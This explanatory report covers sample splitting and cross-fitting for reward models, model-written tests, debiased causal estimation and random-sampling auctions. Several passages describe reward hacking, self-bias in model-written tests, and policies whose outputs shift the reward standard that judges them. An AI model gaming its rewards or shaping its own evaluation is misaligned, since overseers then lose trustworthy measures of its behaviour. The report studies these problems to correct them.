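# Sample splitting and cross-fitting when an AI model's own outputs shape how it is judged

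## How a model's outputs can shape the standard it is judged by

Sample splitting is a statistical practice in which an analyst builds a measuring tool on one part of a data set and applies it only to the other part. Cross-fitting repeats this with the parts taking turns, so that every item is measured by a tool it did not help build. Statisticians use both to remove a bias that arises when they build a tool from the same observations they measure with it. AI developers face a problem that looks similar. They judge a model's outputs with reward models, tests and collections of known failures, which they often make from that same model's outputs. This report calls whatever does the judging the *standard*. Whether a split helps depends on how the model's outputs got into the standard. The relevant work is spread across statistics, economics and machine learning, and researchers in these fields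 seldom cite one another.

### A reward model fitted to the policy's own answers

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use the ratings to optimise the language model.

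Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a news article. The language model produces two summaries, and a person picks the better one. The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that turns prompts or situations into outputs. An output from its current version is an *on-policy sample*. The person's choice is a *preference comparison*, which records which summary won but not by how much or why. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number instead of text. That number is a proxy for how much people would like the output.

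Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is rewritten as e raised to a score r, this becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two summaries with equal scores each win half the time. A summary that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. These win rates depend only on the difference in scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all comparisons. This penalty is large when the rejected summary scores well above the chosen one.

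The policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In textbook reinforcement learning, the rewards come from a fixed environment. Lambert points out that developers replace this environment with a reward model learned from preferences. Those preferences are about the policy's own answers, which makes the process a loop.

How often a reward model is updated on the policy's outputs varies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers of language models often run the steps one after another and collect new comparisons after some number of training rounds. Each new reward model is then trained on comparisons of answers from a policy that the old reward model shaped. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method,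 SAVE, that deliberately updates the reward model on the policy's responses at every training step. SAVE scores a batch of responses with the current reward model, keeps the prompts that have both high-scoring and low-scoring responses, updates the reward model on them, and trains the policy on the new rewards. Early in training, it uses only responses with widely separated scores, and the required margin shrinks over time.

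*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies an even tighter version, in which the reward comes from the spread of the policy's own answers to a question. It calls this *policy–reward coupling*. One measure of the coupling compares the reward used for the update with the score an answer would get from its own policy's answers alone. A second measure, noise, is the average gap between the reward used and a reward that checks the answer against the truth. With a single policy, noise built up during training and the rewards stayed closely tied to the policy's own confidence.

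### Tests that models write, and tests made from their failures

Models also write evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do or tends to do. For Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), language models generated the questions, and crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates much more of the process. Given a description of a behaviour, a model invents scenarios, plays the user and any software tools in the conversation, and scores the transcript from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in a comparison of 16 models, including Claude models. The choice of model matters. In tests of one planted quirk, the altered model and the normal one scored about one point apart when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points apart when other models did. Opus 4.1 agreed best with human graders,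 with a rank correlation of 0.86 on 40 transcripts, though Gupta and colleagues think this is partly because they had refined the grading prompts using the failures of Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such tools are in regular use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) mentions work at the UK AI Security Institute with a related tool that audits models in model-generated scenarios. If a model helps to write the test it takes, its score may be too high, a problem *Silencer* (2025) calls *self-bias*.

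Other tests are built from tasks that models have failed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 tasks that are easy for people. They kept a candidate task only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and at least one of seven models had to fail each variant of a task. Kelly and colleagues accept that this selects for blind spots and does not give a fair sample of everyday requests. They also note that 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after collection had ended, so the failures used to select the tasks were mostly those of these models' predecessors and competitors. The tested models' outputs still had some influence later, through the quality audit and the choice of which variant to drop.

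A model's outputs can also directly affect which questions a test contains. The method in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) searches for questions that draw biased answers from each target model, aiming for 50 per model for each sensitive attribute. Some models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, showed so little bias that the search reached its limit of 20 rounds with fewer questions saved, and another model had to fill the gaps. A model that shows less bias therefore contributes fewer questions to the test. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses language models to turn scientific findings into questions, then drops any multiple-choice question that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer correctly. The purpose, to remove questions that a model could answer from memory, is sensible.

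### Own-sample influence and shared-source influence

One expression covers all of these arrangements. Let y_i be an output and D the data that built the standard. The output's score is

s(y_i; D).

For a reward model, D is the set of compared answers with their labels. For a model-written test, D is the material the writing model produced. For a benchmark of failures, D includes the record of which answers were wrong. The notation includes D because the same output could have received a different score with different data.

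*Own-sample influence* is the effect that including an output in D has on that output's own score. A natural way to measure it is to rebuild the standard without the output and take the difference, s(y_i; D) − s(y_i; D without y_i). For example, if a labeller mistakenly picks the worse of two summaries, a reward model flexible enough to memorise that comparison will score the bad summary highly, and a policy trained on this score will learn from the labeller's mistake. Such overfitting is a familiar concern, and Lambert reports that reward models are usually trained on the comparisons only once. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a close counterpart in econometrics called *own-observation bias*, which arises when an estimate depends on the same observations to which the analyst then applies it. The paper is about economic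 data, so the parallel with reward models is an inference.

In plain RLHF, own-sample influence may be rarer than it first appears, because the policy trains mostly on new answers that no labeller has seen rather than the old ones in D. It is a more obvious concern for a method like SAVE, where the responses that update the reward model come from the same batch as those that train the policy.

*Shared-source influence* is the effect that having other outputs from the same policy in D has on an output's score. Suppose the policy's better summaries all open with the same stock phrase. People choose those summaries because they are better, but the reward model can learn to reward the phrase as well as the quality. A new summary that opens with the phrase then gets a higher score, although it was never in any comparison. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) treats this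 as a vulnerability of RLHF, since the policy supplies the answers and the labels do not record why one is better.

Both effects differ from ordinary *reward hacking*, where a policy learns to produce outputs that score well on a faulty standard without being good. Reward hacking can happen even when the policy has contributed nothing to D. If developers rewarded summaries for their length, the policy would learn to pad them, even though its outputs had no influence on the length rule. A policy can exploit a frozen reward model in the same way. Casper and colleagues note that language models often drift into nonsense during reinforcement learning unless developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, typically, the learned reward can keep rising as optimisation gets stronger, while true preference levels off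 or falls. Experimenters detect this with a *gold score*, the best measure of true quality they have. The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and no way of dividing the data would fix a length rule.

### A split with four answers

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) introduced the name *cross-fitting* for a procedure in which the analyst swaps the roles of a main and an auxiliary sample and averages the results. The parts of the data are called *folds*.

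Suppose four answers, y_1 to y_4, all deserve a 5 out of 10. A human grader gives three of them a 5 but mistakenly gives y_1 a 9. A crude standard assigns every answer the average grade of the answers in D. Fold A contains y_1 and y_2, and fold B contains y_3 and y_4.

| Answer | Fold | Human grade | Score when D holds all four | Cross-fitted score | Data behind the cross-fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
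| y_1 | A | 9 | 6 | 5 | fold B |
| y_2 | A | 5 | 6 | 5 | fold B |
| y_3 | B | 5 | 6 | 7 | fold A |
| y_4 | B | 5 | 6 | 7 | fold A |

Without a split, every answer scores 6. Removing y_1 from D lowers its score to 5, so its own-sample influence is one point. Plain sample splitting would build the standard on fold B and score only fold A, leaving y_3 and y_4 without scores. Cross-fitting then also builds the standard on fold A and scores fold B, so all four answers get scores. With more folds, an answer in fold k still receives s(y_i; D without fold k). Ahrens and colleagues give efficiency as the reason for rotating the folds, because a single split uses only part of the data for each task.

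The mistaken 9 no longer helps y_1, but it now raises y_3 and y_4 to 7, further from the truth than before. Cross-fitting has removed the link between an answer's error and its own score. With many answers and independent errors, mistakes like this one would largely average out.

In a variation of this example, all four answers still deserve a 5, but the grader gives each a 7 because it overrates a trait they share. The scores are the same with or without the split, so own-sample influence is zero, but they are still two points too high.

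The statistical argument for cross-fitting assumes that the folds are independent. When observations come in groups, such as repeated measurements of one person, Ahrens and colleagues keep each group in a single fold. In RLHF, this would mean at least keeping all answers to one prompt together. But answers to different prompts still come from one policy, and if the policy is treated as the group, all the answers belong in one fold and there is no data for the other.

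### What to do about the loop

A 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues listed the joint training of reward model and policy as a distinct problem. The reward model shapes the policy, and the policy determines what data the reward model learns from. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, while features that it underrates disappear, a process known as auto-induced distributional shift. Errors can accumulate this way, and once the policy stops producing varied alternatives, feedback can do little to correct them. Training the reward model only on old data breaks this loop, but the reward model then tends to be inaccurate on the new kinds of output that the policy learns to produce. Developers who collect fresh comparisons too often waste labels, and those who wait too long let the policy drift toward outputs for which the scores mean little. Casper and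 colleagues classed these difficulties as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address them.

There are three main views on what such a method should look like. One is that the samples should be split, because statistics and auction theory both offer reasons not to judge something by a standard it helped to set, though applying those reasons to AI training is mostly an inference. Another is that splitting is not enough, because two folds of one policy's outputs share that policy's tendencies. A third is that the standard should be updated as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on the first policy's samples becomes inaccurate on a later policy's samples, and that ordinary training stalls early. It proposes repeatedly correcting the reward model towards the current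 policy, without collecting new data. If that is right, a standard can fail because it is too loosely related to the policy it judges, and a split that held back the newest samples could make the problem worse.

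## The case for splitting from causal inference

The most developed argument for splitting comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Ahrens and colleagues revisit an example from MTurk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay. An economist wants to know how much faster workers take up a job when it pays more. Well-paid jobs also differ from badly paid ones in type and difficulty, so the economist has to account for these features, some of which appear only in the text of the job description. A machine-learning model can make predictions from that text, but its errors can carry over into the estimated effect of pay, and splitting prevents one of the ways this can happen.

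### Two predictions and an estimate

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, a later version of the paper that introduced the name cross-fitting, start from a *partially linear model*. For job i, let Y_i be the outcome (the logarithm of the time until someone takes the job), T_i the treatment (the logarithm of the pay) and X_i the job's other features, known as controls. Then

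Y_i = θT_i + g(X_i) + U_i

T_i = m(X_i) + V_i.

The economist wants to estimate θ, the effect of pay. The function g describes how the other features affect the outcome, and m gives the average pay for a job with those features. Both functions can have any shape. U_i is noise in the outcome, with mean zero whatever the pay and features. V_i is the part of the pay that the features don't explain, with mean zero whatever the features.

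The economist has no interest in g or m as such, but needs estimates of both, ĝ and m̂. These are the auxiliary models. Subtracting m̂(X_i) from the pay leaves V̂_i, an estimate of the unexplained part. The estimate of θ is then

θ̂ = Σ V̂_i (Y_i − ĝ(X_i)) / Σ V̂_i T_i.

If the auxiliary models were perfect, the only error in θ̂ would be ordinary sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. Anything that imperfect models add has to shrink faster than that, or the economist's confidence intervals will be wrong. It is therefore convenient to multiply all errors by √n, so that sampling noise keeps a constant size and everything else should go to zero. On this scale, Chernozhukov and colleagues find that imperfect models add a term that depends on the product of the errors in ĝ and m̂, plus a remainder that contains

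R = (1/√n) Σ V_i (ĝ(X_i) − g(X_i)).

R multiplies the auxiliary model's error on each job by the noise in that job's pay. The case for splitting depends on what happens when the error and the noise are related.

### Why the remainder vanishes with a split

Suppose the economist fits ĝ on one half of the jobs and computes R on the other half. The argument then takes four steps.

1. Hold the first half fixed. ĝ is now a fixed function, and its error on a job in the second half depends only on that job's features.
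2. V_i has mean zero for jobs with any given features, so V_i times that error also has mean zero. R therefore has mean zero, however bad ĝ is.
3. The jobs are independent, so the variances of the products simply add up. The variance of R is roughly the variance of V_i times the mean squared error of ĝ.
4. If ĝ approaches g as the data grow, this variance goes to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with a small variance is unlikely to be far from its mean, so R goes to zero too.

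Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, proves a general version in a few lines. The proof holds for an auxiliary model of any complexity, such as a random forest, as long as the model's error shrinks.

Without a split, the analyst uses the same data to fit the auxiliary model and to compute the estimate, which Kennedy calls "double-dipping", and step 2 fails. The outcome Y_i includes θT_i, and T_i includes V_i, so a model fitted to Y_i can make an error on job i that is correlated with V_i. When it does, the products no longer average to zero.

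Chernozhukov and colleagues show how little of this it takes. They construct an artificial auxiliary model that leaks a small fraction λ of each outcome into its own prediction:

ĝ(X_i) = g(X_i) + λ(Y_i − g(X_i)), where λ = n^(−1/2 + ε) and ε is a small positive number.

Subtracting this model's predictions from the outcome leaves (1 − λ)(θT_i + U_i), because the model has absorbed a fraction λ of the treatment effect along with the noise. The estimate therefore centres on (1 − λ)θ, even though the model is excellent by the usual measures, with an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

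Suppose θ is 1, both noise terms have variance 1, the economist knows m exactly, and ε is 0.1. With 10,000 observations, λ is about 0.025, so the estimate is about 2.5% too low. The standard error is only 0.01, so the bias is two and a half standard errors and a 95% confidence interval will usually miss the true value. With a million observations, the bias falls to 0.004 and the standard error to 0.001, which makes the bias four standard errors, so the confidence interval becomes less trustworthy with more data. When Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a model of this kind, two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same.

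### A model that memorises its data

If λ is 1, the auxiliary model returns each outcome in its training data. A one-nearest-neighbour model does this. It predicts an outcome by copying the one from the training observation with the most similar controls, and on its own training data, each observation is its own nearest neighbour.

Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, tried this on simulated data. Their g and m were linear functions of a single control, and both noise terms were normal with variance 1. Their estimator, closely related to the one above, predicts both the outcome and the treatment from the control, then regresses the leftover outcome on the leftover treatment. These are the results for 1,000 simulated data sets of 50 observations each.

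| | Bias | Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | Average estimated standard error | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Two folds | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.135 | 80.5% |

The zero spread suggests that the unsplit estimate broke down completely. Both auxiliary models memorise their data, so nothing is left over from either the outcome or the treatment, and the estimate is zero divided by zero. The software presumably returned the same default value every time, in which case 0.500 is the distance between that default and the true effect. That figure is a poor guide to the bias from a model that memorises only part of its data. Increasing the sample to 1,000 observations left the bias at 0.500 without a split, while with two folds it was zero to three decimal places.

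Using two folds centred the estimate on the true value, but the confidence intervals were still too narrow. About 80% of them contained the true effect, and about 82% did with 1,000 observations. Chen and colleagues suspect that the estimated standard error omits some of the variance from splitting. Another likely cause is the auxiliary nearest-neighbour model, which copies one neighbour's outcome, noise included. Even with splitting, its error never shrinks to zero, so step 4 of the argument fails.

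### The K-fold procedure

With K folds, cross-fitting the estimate of θ works as follows.

1. Divide the observations at random into K folds of about equal size.
2. For each fold, fit the auxiliary models on all the observations outside it.
3. Use those models to compute V̂_i and Y_i − ĝ(X_i) for the observations inside the fold.
4. Pool these values from all the folds and solve for a single θ̂.
5. Compute the standard error as if the auxiliary models were exactly right.

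Chernozhukov and colleagues also describe a version that estimates θ separately in each fold and averages the results, but they generally recommend pooling because it is more stable. In theory, the number of folds makes no difference in large samples. In their examples and simulations, four or five folds worked better than two, probably because each auxiliary model is then trained on more data.

Dividing the data at random adds some noise. Ahrens and colleagues estimated how much a hospital admission raises a patient's out-of-pocket medical spending. Across five random divisions of the same data, one of their estimates ranged from $3,204 to $3,486, a gap of roughly 30% of the estimate's standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure several times and reporting the median. They treat large variation across the repetitions as a sign of a deeper problem, such as unstable auxiliary models.

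### Orthogonal scores

Splitting deals with R, but auxiliary models cause errors in other ways too. Suppose the economist skips m̂, subtracts ĝ from the outcome and regresses the result on pay itself. The error in θ̂ now includes the average of T_i(g(X_i) − ĝ(X_i)). Pay, unlike V_i, doesn't average to zero, so this term can be large even if ĝ comes from a separate half of the data. Flexible models make the problem worse because they rely on *regularisation*, which biases predictions towards simpler patterns to stop the model from fitting noise. The resulting error usually shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. When Chernozhukov and colleagues tried this shortcut with a random forest, the estimates were badly biased.

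Using V̂_i in place of pay solves the problem because the errors of the two auxiliary models are then multiplied together. With 10,000 observations, two models that are each off by 0.1 contribute an error of about 0.01. In general, if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than 1/√n.

The general form of this idea is the *Neyman orthogonal score*. A score, in this sense, is a function ψ of the data whose average is zero at the true θ, and the analyst estimates θ by finding the value that makes the average zero in the sample. Let W be the data for one observation, η the true auxiliary functions and η′ any alternative to them. The score is orthogonal if

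d/dr E[ψ(W; θ, η + r(η′ − η))] = 0 at r = 0.

In other words, a small error in the auxiliary functions has almost no effect on the average score. The regression on raw pay fails this condition, but the version with V̂_i meets it.

Ahrens and colleagues ran two simulations to see how much each ingredient matters. In one, every method used an orthogonal score, but only some used cross-fitting. The task was to estimate an effect using 200 *instruments*, variables that influence the treatment but affect the outcome only through it. Only six of the 200 carried any information, and the true effect was zero. With boosted trees (an ensemble of small decision trees) as the auxiliary model and no cross-fitting, the bias was 0.374, and none of the 95% intervals in 1,000 runs contained the true effect. With five-fold cross-fitting, the bias was −0.020, and 95.9% of the intervals contained the true effect.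 The problem isn't limited to machine learning, since a standard linear method without cross-fitting had a bias of 0.323 and also produced no interval that contained the true effect.

The other simulation was based on 9,915 observations of American households. Its aim was to estimate how much eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan raises a household's net financial assets, and the true effect was about $6,889. Regression adjustment uses only a model of the outcome, while inverse propensity weighting uses only a model of who is eligible. Augmented inverse propensity weighting uses both models and is the only one of the three methods with an orthogonal score.

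| Method | Orthogonal | Cross-fitted | Bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented weighting | Yes | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |
| Augmented weighting | Yes | No | $142 | 91.1% |
| Regression adjustment | No | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
| Regression adjustment | No | No | $644 | 81.5% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | No | Yes | $756 | 85.1% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | No | No | $747 | 85.3% |

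The intervals for the four non-orthogonal rows use the true spread of the estimates, which a real analyst wouldn't know. Even with this advantage they performed poorly, and cross-fitting hardly helped. Most of the improvement here came from orthogonality, whereas in the simulation with instruments it came from cross-fitting. There is good reason to use both, because an analyst can't always tell in advance which problem will be larger.

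### What the guarantee assumes

The theory assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. It covers a single analysis of a data set and does not address repeated reuse of the same held-out data.

The auxiliary models must also be accurate enough, and the usual benchmark is that their errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Ahrens and colleagues warn that many of the available proofs don't apply to standard software with its default settings. If the true function is complex and has no simplifying structure, no known method reaches the benchmark. For a fairly smooth function of 50 controls, Kennedy gives a best achievable rate of n^(−1/12). At that rate, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data, compared with 16 times at n^(−1/4). When Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed the MTurk data, reasonable choices of learner gave substantially different estimates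 of the effect of pay.

Splitting also doesn't remove *confounding*, where something outside the controls affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose employers on MTurk pay more for tedious jobs, workers avoid tedious jobs, and the data contain no measure of tedium. Higher pay will seem less effective than it is. Tedious jobs appear in every fold, so models fitted on different folds share the same bias. More data would only make the economist more confident in the wrong answer. As Kennedy explains, the statistical results hold for a quantity defined by the observed data, and whether that quantity is the causal effect depends on assumptions about the world, such as the absence of unmeasured confounding.

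### From the 1950s to double machine learning

Orthogonal scores and sample splitting are both decades old. Jerzy Neyman introduced orthogonal scores in 1959, in work on hypothesis tests. Hasminskii and Ibragimov used sample splitting in 1978, and Kennedy thinks it appealed early on mainly because it simplified proofs. In 1982 Peter Bickel set aside a small and shrinking share of the sample to fit the auxiliary functions, and in 1986 Anton Schick used two halves. Economists took up splitting for a more practical reason, as when Angrist and Krueger used it in 1995 to reduce the bias from having many instruments.

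The classical alternative was to restrict how complex the auxiliary model could be. Under *Donsker conditions*, the set of functions that the model might produce is simple enough for R to vanish even without a split. These conditions suit smooth functions of a few variables, but they fail when the number of controls grows with the sample. Less strict restrictions can still be limiting. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a model with many candidate terms of which only s matter. Without splitting, the theory requires s² to be much smaller than n, so with 10,000 observations s must be far below 100. Splitting relaxes this requirement to s being much smaller than n, which here means far below 10,000.

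Chernozhukov and colleagues combined orthogonal scores with cross-fitting in a general method called *double/debiased machine learning*. The method is "double" because the analyst predicts both the treatment and the outcome.

### When stability makes a split unnecessary

Splitting leaves each auxiliary model with less data to learn from. Chen and colleagues argue that splitting is often unnecessary, and that an analyst can safely reuse the data if no single observation has much influence on the auxiliary model.

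They make this precise with *leave-one-out stability*. Take the data, replace observation l with a fresh independent draw, and refit the auxiliary model to get ĝ^(−l). Let h be any part of the score that depends on the auxiliary model. The condition is that the average change

E|h(Z_l; ĝ) − h(Z_l; ĝ^(−l))|

shrinks faster than 1/√n, where Z_l is the original observation. The typical change in h on a completely new observation must shrink faster than 1/√n as well. If the score is also orthogonal and the auxiliary model meets the usual accuracy benchmark, then under mild further conditions the unsplit estimate has the same large-sample behaviour that splitting would guarantee. The leaky model from earlier narrowly fails the test. Replacing an observation changes the model's prediction for it by roughly λ, which is slightly larger than 1/√n.

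One way to get stability is *bagging*, which means fitting the same kind of model to many random subsamples and averaging the predictions. If each subsample contains m of the n observations, each observation appears in a fraction m/n of the subsamples, so its influence is also about m/n. If m is much smaller than √n, this influence is much smaller than 1/√n.

Chen and colleagues tested bagging with nearest-neighbour models in the same 50-observation setting, using subsamples of about seven, and found no benefit from splitting. The bias was 0.021 without a split and 0.022 with one. Splitting raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.151 to 0.173 and lowered the share of intervals containing the true effect from 91.7% to 86.6%.

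The condition for this result can't be relaxed in general. Chen and colleagues construct an example in which the change shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√n and the guarantee fails. Small subsamples also produce crude models. For bagged nearest neighbours, their proof delivers both stability and sufficient accuracy only if the controls effectively vary in fewer than two dimensions, which would rule out most uses of text. Ahrens and colleagues note that other ways of avoiding cross-fitting exist for relatively few machine-learning tools. In simulations, cross-fitting with flexible learners did about as well as those alternatives when the conditions for those alternatives held, and better when they didn't. Splitting is therefore the safer default for an analyst who can't verify that a model is stable.

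In AI training, the reward model would take the place of the auxiliary model, though this is an inference from this work. A reward model that no single comparison could noticeably change might not need a split. The shared trait that the grader overrated in the four-answer example is like the unrecorded tedium of the MTurk jobs, in that splitting the data fixes neither problem. Ordinary RLHF also seems to lack a counterpart to the orthogonal score. The policy trains directly on the reward model's output, so the reward model's errors would affect training even with a split.

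## The case for splitting from auction theory

In the MTurk example, the job adverts stay the same however the economist analyses them, but bidders in an auction can work out how the seller will use their bids and bid accordingly. *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) describes *mechanism design* as the design of algorithms whose inputs come from people who may want to influence the outcome, and who therefore need a reason to report honestly. Cross-fitting removes a bias from data that don't change in response to the analysis, but in an auction a split also has to remove the bidders' incentive to bid dishonestly.

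The research in this section is about selling things, so applying it to AI training is an inference. It may apply because training adapts a policy to the rule that scores it, much as buyers adapt to the rules of a sale. If the policy's outputs also help set the standard they are judged by, training can favour outputs that score well because they shift that standard.

### Why a bid should not affect the bidder's own price

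Suppose a seller can make unlimited copies of a film at no cost, and three people each want one. A copy is worth $10 to Ann, $10 to Ben and $4 to Cara, but the seller doesn't know this. The seller asks for sealed bids and then sets whichever single price would bring in the most money. If all three bid honestly, the seller picks $10, because selling two copies at that price brings in $20, while selling three at $4 brings in $12.

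Ann can do better by bidding $4. The bids are then $10, $4 and $4, so a price of $10 would bring in only $10, and a price of $4 would still bring in $12. The seller picks $4, and Ann gets a film worth $10 to her for $4. Ben could gain in the same way. The seller's rule finds the best price if bids are honest, but it gives people a reason to underbid.

An auction is *truthful* if bidding one's true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the other bidders do. The classic example is the second-price auction for a single item, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid affects whether they win, but not the price they pay if they do.

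Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues prove in *Competitive Auctions* that an auction without randomness is truthful exactly when the seller sets each bidder's price using only the other bids. Suppose that, with everyone else's bids fixed, Ann could win by bidding $9 and pay $7, or win by bidding $6 and pay $5. If the film were worth $9 to her, she would do better by bidding $6. In a truthful auction, all of Ann's winning bids must therefore lead to the same price. Any bid above that price must also win, because otherwise a bidder who valued the film at that amount would gain by switching to a winning bid. They count a randomised auction as truthful if it amounts to picking at random among truthful auctions, so the result covers randomised auctions too.

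For an auction to be truthful in every case, a bid must have no influence on the bidder's own price. This is stricter than what statisticians need, since they can sometimes skip the split if no single observation has much influence on the auxiliary model.

### The random-sampling auction

A seller could meet this condition by fixing a price in advance, but would then learn nothing from the bids about what people will pay. The *random-sampling auction* lets the seller learn from the bids and is still truthful. It has three steps.

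1. Flip a fair coin for each bidder to place them in one of two halves.
2. For each half, find the single price that would bring in the most money from the bids in that half.
3. Offer each half the price from the other half. Everyone who bid at least that much buys at that price, and everyone else gets nothing.

This is essentially cross-fitting with two folds, where the standard is a price.

Lying can't help a bidder here. For any result of the coin flips, let v be the film's value to Ann and t the price from the other half. Her bid is not in that half, so she can't change t.

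- If v is greater than t, an honest bid wins and leaves her better off by v − t. Any other bid of at least t has the same result, and a bid below t loses her the film.
- If v is less than t, an honest bid loses and costs her nothing. To win, she would have to bid at least t and pay more than the film is worth to her.
- If v equals t, she gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

Honesty is therefore Ann's best choice however the coins land, and she doesn't need to know anything about the other bidders.

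With three bidders there are eight equally likely sets of coin flips. Swapping the two halves makes no difference, so the eight sets form four pairs. When all three bidders land in the same half, the other half has no bids to set a price, and the table uses zero as the seller's assumed revenue.

| How the bidders divide | Sets of flips | Prices offered | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 2 | None | $0 |
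| Ann and Ben; Cara | 2 | $4 to Ann and Ben, $10 to Cara | $8 |
| Ann and Cara; Ben | 2 | $10 to everyone | $20 |
| Ben and Cara; Ann | 2 | $10 to everyone | $20 |

The seller earns $12 on average, compared with $20 for a seller who knew the true values. If Ann bids $4 instead of the $10 the film is worth to her, she still pays $4 when Cara is alone in the other half. When the price is $10, she misses a film that would have cost her exactly what it was worth to her. If she bids $3, she also misses the chance to buy at $4.

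### Leaving out only one bid

The seller can keep bidders truthful without holding back half of the bids, by offering each person the price that would earn the most from everyone else's bids. Without Ann's bid, the best price for the remaining $10 and $4 is $10, so Ann is offered $10. The same goes for Ben. Cara is also offered $10, and the seller earns the full $20 from Ann and Ben.

Goldberg and colleagues show that this method can fail badly. Suppose 10 people bid $10 and 90 people bid $1. A single price of either $10 or $1 would bring in $100. For someone who bid $10, the other bids are nine at $10 and 90 at $1. A price of $10 would bring in $90 from those bidders and a price of $1 would bring in $99, so this person pays $1. For someone who bid $1, the other bids still include all ten at $10, so the best price is $10 and this person buys nothing. The seller makes ten sales at $1 each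 and earns $10 instead of $100. No one's bid affected their own price, but because the two prices were tied, leaving out a single bid was enough to produce the wrong price for every bidder.

A random split usually raises much more revenue from these bids. Suppose each half has 50 people, with six of the high bidders in one half and four in the other. The half with six produces a price of $10, and four people in the other half buy at that price. The half with four produces a price of $1, and all 50 people in the other half buy. The total revenue is $90.

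Goldberg and colleagues prove that every auction that involves no chance and ignores the order of the bids has similar bad cases. With 100 bidders, any such auction will, for some set of bids, earn at most 2% of what the best single price with at least two buyers would bring in. Holding out smaller folds tended to help in the causal-inference simulations, but in an auction the most extreme version, holding out one bid at a time, can lose almost all of the revenue.

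### What the split costs the seller

Economists have traditionally designed auctions around a known distribution of what people are willing to pay. Goldberg and colleagues instead ask for a guarantee that holds for every possible set of bids. They compare an auction's revenue with the most that a seller who knew everyone's value could earn from a single price with at least two buyers. They require two because a truthful auction has to set each bidder's price from the other bids, so if one bidder valued the film at far more than everyone else, no such auction could be sure of collecting a fixed share of that value.

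An auction's *competitive ratio* is the benchmark divided by the auction's expected revenue, for the worst possible set of bids. An auction is *competitive* if this ratio stays below a fixed limit however many bidders there are. The bids from Ann, Ben and Cara give a ratio of 20/12, or about 1.7, but other bids can give a higher one. Suppose there are just two bidders, one at $10 and one at $10.01. Half the time they land in different halves, and then the higher bidder pays $10 and the other refuses to pay $10.01. Expected revenue is $5, a quarter of the $20 benchmark.

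Researchers suspect that the random-sampling auction's worst possible ratio is four, but this has been difficult to prove. The first proof gave a limit of 7,600. Feige, Flaxman and colleagues (2005) cut this to 15 in *On the Competitive Ratio of the Random Sampling Auction*, and Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan (2013) reduced it to 4.68 in *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods*, which still seems to be the best proven limit. The 2013 paper also proved a limit of 4 when at least six people bid the benchmark price or more, and about 3.5 when that number is very large.

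Some loss can persist even with many bidders. Feige and colleagues consider bids of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for which every price brings in the same total. A price then looks best in one half only because, by chance, that half contains unusually many of the bids above it. The other half contains unusually few, so the price does badly there. The loss is smaller in most markets. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if all bids lie within a fixed range, the auction's revenue approaches the best single-price revenue as the number of bidders grows.

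Part of the loss comes from requiring truthfulness and would remain under any other truthful design. Goldberg and colleagues show that no truthful auction can guarantee a ratio below about 2.42 for every number of bidders. *Optimal Competitive Auctions* (Chen, Gravin and Lu, 2014) proves that this limit is achievable but doesn't spell out a practical auction. The exact limit is 2 for two bidders and 13/6 for three. A simple variant of the random-sampling auction has a proven ratio of 4. The seller works out the best revenue from one half of the bidders, then tries to collect that amount from the other half by finding the largest group who could afford to split it equally.

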